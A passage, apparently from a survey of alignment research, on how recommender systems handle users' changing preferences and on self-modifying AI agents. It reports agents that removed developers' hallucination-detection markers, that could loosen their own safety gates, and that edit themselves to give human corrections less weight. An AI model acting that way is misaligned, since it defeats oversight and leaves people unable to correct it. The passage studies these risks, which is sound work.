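| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Pushes Derek, who would have kept his ambition |
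| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Never nudges Diana |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer selects | Pushes Derek, if the designer selects his ambition |
| Unanimous | All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Never nudges Diana |

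The initial standard has a second fault. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and later begins to change his mind, the system will steer him back toward his earlier beliefs.

Current recommenders that count clicks as they happen are close to the real-time standard. Language models learn partly from people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to the final standard. Carroll and colleagues think this training may help explain why the models flatter their users.

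Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, even though most people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Including $\theta$ in the state of the world doesn't help, since one still has to decide which $\theta$ scores each step. Once somebody has chosen that standard, adding the history to the state turns the problem into an ordinary decision process.

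These failures depend on intuitions about people and scores that Carroll and colleagues invented. Some readers may think that Derek should become a poet anyway. The match between Bob and Diana also suggests that the model omits whatever distinguishes their cases, such as whether the system changed someone's mind by deceiving them. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, which could separate the two cases. Somebody would still have to find out those scores, and the system might influence the scores too.

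### Systems that rewrite themselves

tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that edit their own source code. One raised its score on a test of fixing real software bugs from 17% to 53%. Another went from 20% to 50% on a benchmark, and also learned to remove the markers its developers used to detect its hallucinations. This can happen without the agent planning to deceive anyone. If a marker lowers the score, a process that keeps the highest-scoring versions will keep those without it.

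Agents can also change without editing their code. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that language-model agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and that they introduced security flaws into tools they made for themselves. This happened even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from limited data. Their answer uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of data points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that classify a number by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$. A learner that raises $d$ whenever this improves its fit will eventually be able to fit any labels on any finite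 set of points, so a good fit will no longer be evidence that it can classify new cases correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that learning is guaranteed for every possible data distribution if and only if the set of all rules the system could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension.

They propose a rule with two gates. A system may accept a modification only if the new rules stay within a family of limited VC dimension that somebody has fixed in advance, and only if

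$$\hat R_{\text{new}} \leq \hat R_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

Here $\hat R$ is the error rate on separate test data, $\varepsilon$ is the most that measurement is likely to be off by, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. The old error may look too high by $\varepsilon$ and the new one too low by $\varepsilon$, so subtracting $2\varepsilon$ leaves a real improvement of at least $\tau$. This also limits the number of changes the system can accept. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, and $\tau$ is 0.02, the limit is ten changes.

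The guarantee holds only while the gates stay in place. A system that can edit the gates may gain by loosening them, so they need protection, and whatever protects them needs protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this regress. Like standard learning theory, the theorem also doesn't cover agents whose actions change their later inputs. A system that exceeds the limit loses the worst-case guarantee but may still learn well in practice.

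Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that improving performance can conflict with staying correctable. They call a system *teachable* if, after any modification it is allowed to make, corrections can still change how it behaves in general. In their simplest example, a learner responds to both task reward and human corrections, and gradually edits its learning rule to give corrections less weight. Suppose a complaint at first lowers a thermostat's target by 2 degrees, and each edit halves the effect. After five edits, the same complaint lowers the target by only about 0.06 degrees. The thermostat may control the temperature better than before, so a test of its present behaviour would not reveal that it has become harder to correct.

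Too much capacity can have a similar effect. A thermostat that can store an unlimited number of exceptions might respond to a complaint on a Tuesday by lowering the temperature only on Tuesdays. Too little capacity can also prevent correction if the system has discarded a concept the correction depends on.

An agent gains nothing by ignoring a correction that improves its performance on the task. It has an incentive to ignore corrections when they lower its measured score, which is also when people most need them to work. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to preserve its ability to respond, and it may lose that ability through edits it makes to itself for speed or accuracy.

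The evidence so far is limited. Wang and colleagues support the argument with a small synthetic study, and point out that ordinary neural networks can also lose their ability to learn from new data after long training. They suggest giving a system the same corrections before and after it modifies itself and comparing the effects. They also suggest reserving some of the system's capacity for future corrections. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes the theorems of Everitt and colleagues as conditional results about idealised agents. It cites experiments in which a system's behaviour shifted over a short series of updates, but leaves open what happens over longer ones. If an update changes the procedure that selects later updates, any guarantee about the old procedure needs checking again.
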